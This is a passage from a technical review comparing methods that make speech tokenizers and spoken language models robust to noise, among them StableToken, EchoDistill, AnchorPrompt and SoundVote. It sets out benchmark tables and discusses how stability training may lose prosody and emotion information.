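### Do steadier units give better answers?

The language tests in both papers used unaltered speech, so they don't show whether the language models are more robust when the sound changes. With 500 units, for instance, the repeated CTC training helped a language model tell real spoken words from invented ones, raising its accuracy from 66.9% to 69.3%. That suggests the new units represent speech sounds better.

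Messica and Adi (2024), in *NAST*, tested both clean and altered speech. Their system represents a recording with a sequence of units plus a single vector for properties of the whole recording, such as the speaker's identity. Part of its training penalises differences between the units of a clean recording and those of an altered copy. With 200 units, this reduced the distance for noise from 33.3 to 11.9. They then trained a language model on the units and had it choose between two endings of a spoken story, where guessing scores 50%.

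| Number of units | Ordinary clustering, clean → altered | NAST, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.3% → 60.0% | 64.5% → 59.3% |
| 100 | 67.2% → 60.6% | 64.1% → 61.8% |
| 200 | 67.6% → 58.0% | 66.7% → 64.5% |

With 200 units, altering the speech lowered the model's score by 9.5 points with ordinary units and by only about 2 with NAST units. But NAST was worse on clean speech in every comparison. With 50 units it was also slightly worse on altered speech, so steadier units helped here only when there were enough of them, and the paper's claim that NAST consistently does better in noise is too strong.

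Newer work tests steadier units with larger language models. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer, the part of a model that produces the units, with five parallel branches. Each branch turns a stretch of sound into a 13-bit code, and a majority vote decides each bit separately. For example, if the correct code is 101 (shortened to three bits here) and noise makes the branches give 101, 111, 111, 001 and 101, three of the five codes are wrong. The vote still gives 101, because the first bit is 1 in four of the codes, the second is 0 in three, and the third is 1 in all five.

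During training, a minority of the five branches receive a noisy copy of the recording, and the system learns to make all five agree. Averaged over six kinds of degradation, its unit edit distance was 10.2, compared with 26.2 for the best of the other tokenizers trained on transcripts.

To test whether this helps a language model, Song and colleagues connected each tokenizer to Qwen2.5-3B and fine-tuned the model to transcribe speech. On clean recordings, the systems did about equally well. In unfamiliar real-world noise as powerful as the speech, the word error rate was 20.3% with StableToken and 29.9% with the tokenizer it was compared against. This is good evidence that a better tokenizer helps the model get the words right in noise, though the tokenizers differ in more than steadiness, including their training data. Removing only the pressure for the branches to agree raised the unit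 edit distance in unfamiliar noise from 11.0 to 17.4 but left the word error rate on clean read speech at 2.0%. Steadiness therefore seems to matter mainly when recordings are difficult.

Understanding spoken commands is a little closer to answering questions than transcription is. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer called ROSETok both to reconstruct clean speech from noisy recordings and to match the output of Whisper's encoder on the clean version. A small language model then had to identify the request in each command, and it scored 93.0 on clean commands and 92.9 on noisy ones.

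ROSETok's score was very steady, but the test used Gaussian noise, the same type used in its training. StableToken lost slightly more, falling from 96.7 to 95.4, but still scored higher than ROSETok in noise. For both tokenizers, the language model received the continuous vectors from just before they are converted into codes. With StableToken's actual codes, the scores were 91.0 without noise and 89.5 with it, so on this task converting the vectors into codes lowered the score more than the noise did.

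### Training a model to keep its clean answer

Many spoken language models don't use discrete units, and in those that do, stable units don't guarantee a stable answer. Another approach is to train the model to respond to altered audio as it does to clean audio.

*EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model. One receives a noisy recording and writes several replies. The other stays fixed and receives the clean recording. At each token of those replies, training moves the first copy's probabilities for the next token towards those of the fixed copy. The first copy also earns a reward for correct answers, plus a bonus for agreeing with the fixed copy. It gets the bonus only when its answer is correct, so training doesn't reward shared mistakes. After training, the developer discards the fixed copy, so the model runs as fast as before.

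The next table shows results on the speech questions of the MMAU benchmark, with noise ten times as powerful as the recording (−10 decibels). Consistency here means agreement between predictions for clean and noisy audio.

| Model | Accuracy in noise, before → after | Consistency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 55.4% → 55.3% | 69.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.8% → 62.9% | 74.6% → 78.0% |
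| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57.3% → 58.5% | 74.6% → 76.5% |

Consistency rose more than accuracy in all three models. Step-Audio-2-mini became almost 6 points more consistent without getting any more questions right.

The benefit is also confined to heavy noise. On a set of 1,200 questions, training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 6.0 points at −10 decibels, 2.1 at −5, 1.2 at 0 and 0.1 at 5, but lowered it by 1.3 points at 10. Across 15 other distortions, such as filtering, clipping, compression and reverberation, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points. On a larger set of clean audio, accuracy went from 76.6% to 77.6%.

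Even the 6-point gain may have little to do with handling noise better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the recordings with silence, training still raised the model's score on the same 1,200 questions by 4.3 points, from 55.0% to 59.3%. The questions and options were in writing, so the trained model may be better at picking a plausible option, or may simply pick one more often.

*AnchorPrompt* uses the same kind of target but keeps the model fixed and trains only eight vectors. The language model processes these vectors as extra tokens between the audio and the written question. Together they contain less than 0.001% as many numbers as the model. For clean recordings and those with moderate noise or masking, the target is the unmodified model's answer to the clean recording, right or wrong. For silent recordings and those with noise 100 times as powerful as the sound, the target is "CANNOT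 DETERMINE".

The figures below are averages over three benchmarks, which mix speech with other sounds and music. The noise conditions are 10 or 0 decibels, and masking silences 40 or 60% of the recording.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise | Consistency in noise | Accuracy with masking | Consistency with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.5% | 57.6% | 80.5% | 54.8% | 74.5% |
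| … with learned vectors | 70.2% | 64.1% | 82.5% | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69.9% | 62.1% | 79.5% | 57.3% | 72.1% |
| … with learned vectors | 75.2% | 73.0% | 86.8% | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 67.2% | 62.9% | 82.6% | 61.1% | 82.7% |
| … with learned vectors | 66.9% | 63.2% | 83.7% | 62.3% | 85.1% |

The improvement is clearest for Qwen3-Omni, where noise used to lower accuracy by 7.8 points and now lowers it by 2.2. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in noise rose by 6.5 points, but its accuracy on clean audio rose by almost as much, so noise still lowers it by about 6 points. Part of this gain on both clean and noisy audio comes from fewer unnecessary refusals. On two of the benchmarks, the original model declined to answer 14 to 16% of clean questions, which counted as wrong answers, and the vectors almost eliminated these refusals. Audio Flamingo 3 never had that problem, and its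 accuracy hardly changed.

The vectors also made all three models usually refuse to answer when the recording was silent. The models still chose an option for at most 6.7% of questions with silent recordings, and they refused at most 0.3% of questions with clean recordings. A written instruction to refuse when there was no sound worked much worse. It had almost no effect on Audio Flamingo 3, and it made Qwen2.5-Omni refuse up to a third of the clean questions on one benchmark.

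However, the models were trained on both refusal conditions, so they may have learned to recognise silence and extreme noise instead of checking whether the audio contains enough information to answer. A harder test would silence only one word, such as "France" in the France question, and leave the rest of the recording clear. The model should still refuse.

Results were mixed for reverberation, which was not part of the training. Consistency rose in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but fell from 82.8% to 78.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni on MMAU. The accuracy lost to reverberation shrank in five combinations and grew in four. EchoDistill had the same difficulty with distortions other than added noise. Training for a model that must cope with echoing rooms should probably include reverberation.

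### Voting over altered copies

A developer who can't retrain a model can still query it several times. The vote of eight described earlier, which made answers steadier when an irrelevant recording was present, used the same input each time and relied on random sampling to vary the answers. *SoundVote* (Bedmutha, Kandepuneni and Chhaglani, 2026) instead makes eight altered copies of the recording, with the pitch, speed or volume changed or a small part masked, and takes the most common answer over these and the original.

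The tests of voting used coughs, cries, laughs, sneezes and breaths, not speech. With the model SenseVoiceSmall, voting raised accuracy on 200 clips from 63.5% to 73.0%, but processing time rose from 0.18 to 1.92 seconds per clip. Using only the original and two pitch-shifted copies gave 70.5% accuracy in 0.68 seconds per clip.

Most of the copies, used alone, led to more wrong answers than the original. Lowering the pitch by two semitones corrected 14 wrong answers but made 31 right ones wrong. Voting can still improve accuracy because different copies lead to errors on different clips, so a wrong answer from one copy is often outvoted.

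Bedmutha and colleagues also counted how often a single altered copy changed the model's answer. The lower-pitched copy did so 28.5% of the time. They didn't report how often the vote's result changes when the recording changes, but there is a reason to expect voting to make answers more stable. Suppose a system votes over copies shifted by −2, 0 and +2 semitones. If someone with a voice two semitones higher asks the same question in the same way, the copies are at 0, +2 and +4 relative to the first voice. Two of these match copies from the first vote, apart from traces left by the pitch-shifting software. If the model gives the same answer to those two, both votes have the same result.

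For spoken questions, the method could help when a word is barely recognisable, since the model might recognise it in a slightly slower copy. It can't help if the word is inaudible in every copy. Ten times the processing would also be hard to accept in a live conversation.

### What training for stability can remove

If an encoder produces the same units for a calm and an angry voice, answers to factual questions become more stable, but the language model cannot tell the two moods apart. Removing differences in pitch has a similar drawback, because pitch carries emphasis and can change what a sentence means. Voting over pitch-shifted copies has a milder form of this problem, since it is a poor way to decide whether a voice is high or low.

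Making the units more stable can also remove information about the words themselves. When Gat and colleagues trained the encoder along with the new network, the units became even more stable but were worse at distinguishing similar speech sounds, so the researchers kept the encoder fixed.

Zhang and colleagues trained smaller versions of ROSETok with and without noisy recordings and tested them on spoken commands. Training with noise raised the score on noisy commands from 11.4 to 60.0 but lowered the score on clean ones from 69.3 to 61.1. The full version, trained on far more data, scored 93.0 on clean commands, but there is no full version trained without noise to compare it with, so we can't tell whether noise training still lowers the clean score.

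The evidence on tone of voice is less direct. In *Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis*, An, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the loudness or pitch of 1,000 recordings, or added very faint noise, and compared how much the codes from four tokenizers changed. The codes from CosyVoice2 changed least, especially when only the loudness changed. Its tokenizer is trained for speech recognition, while the other three are trained to reconstruct the sound. When the researchers tried to control the loudness of single characters in speech generated through CosyVoice2, the effect was marginal.

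This fits the idea that training for recognition discards prosody, but An and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis because they tested just one tokenizer of that type. Some prosody also remains, since they could still control the pitch and length of characters through the same codes. Losing prosody doesn't guarantee robustness to noise either. In the tests by Song and colleagues, which used stronger degradation, CosyVoice2's tokenizer had an average unit edit distance of 38.7, nearly four times StableToken's.

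On clean speech, language models using StableToken recognised emotions about as well as those using other tokenizers, and in noise they did better. Training a tokenizer to ignore noise therefore doesn't have to remove information about the speaker's emotions. But the other tokenizers were also trained for speech recognition, so all the tokenizers, including StableToken, may already have lost some of that information.

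A direct test would be to train two tokenizers that differ only in whether their training included pitch changes, then compare them on pairs of recordings that differ only in emphasis. Unit edit distance can't replace this test. Raising a whole sentence by four semitones preserves its melody, so a tokenizer could produce the same units before and after the shift and still encode which word is emphasized. A tokenizer that discarded pitch altogether might get the same score.

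The discarded information could also be stored separately. The units in NAST contain less information about the speaker than ordinary ones, but Messica and Adi could identify the speaker 93 to 98% of the time from the separate vector for the whole recording. A language model given both could use the steady units for the words and the vector for the voice. That might work for mood, which often lasts a whole sentence, but it wouldn't work for emphasis, because a vector averaged over a recording of "Lena only lent Mark the bike" can't show whether the speaker stressed "Mark" or "bike".
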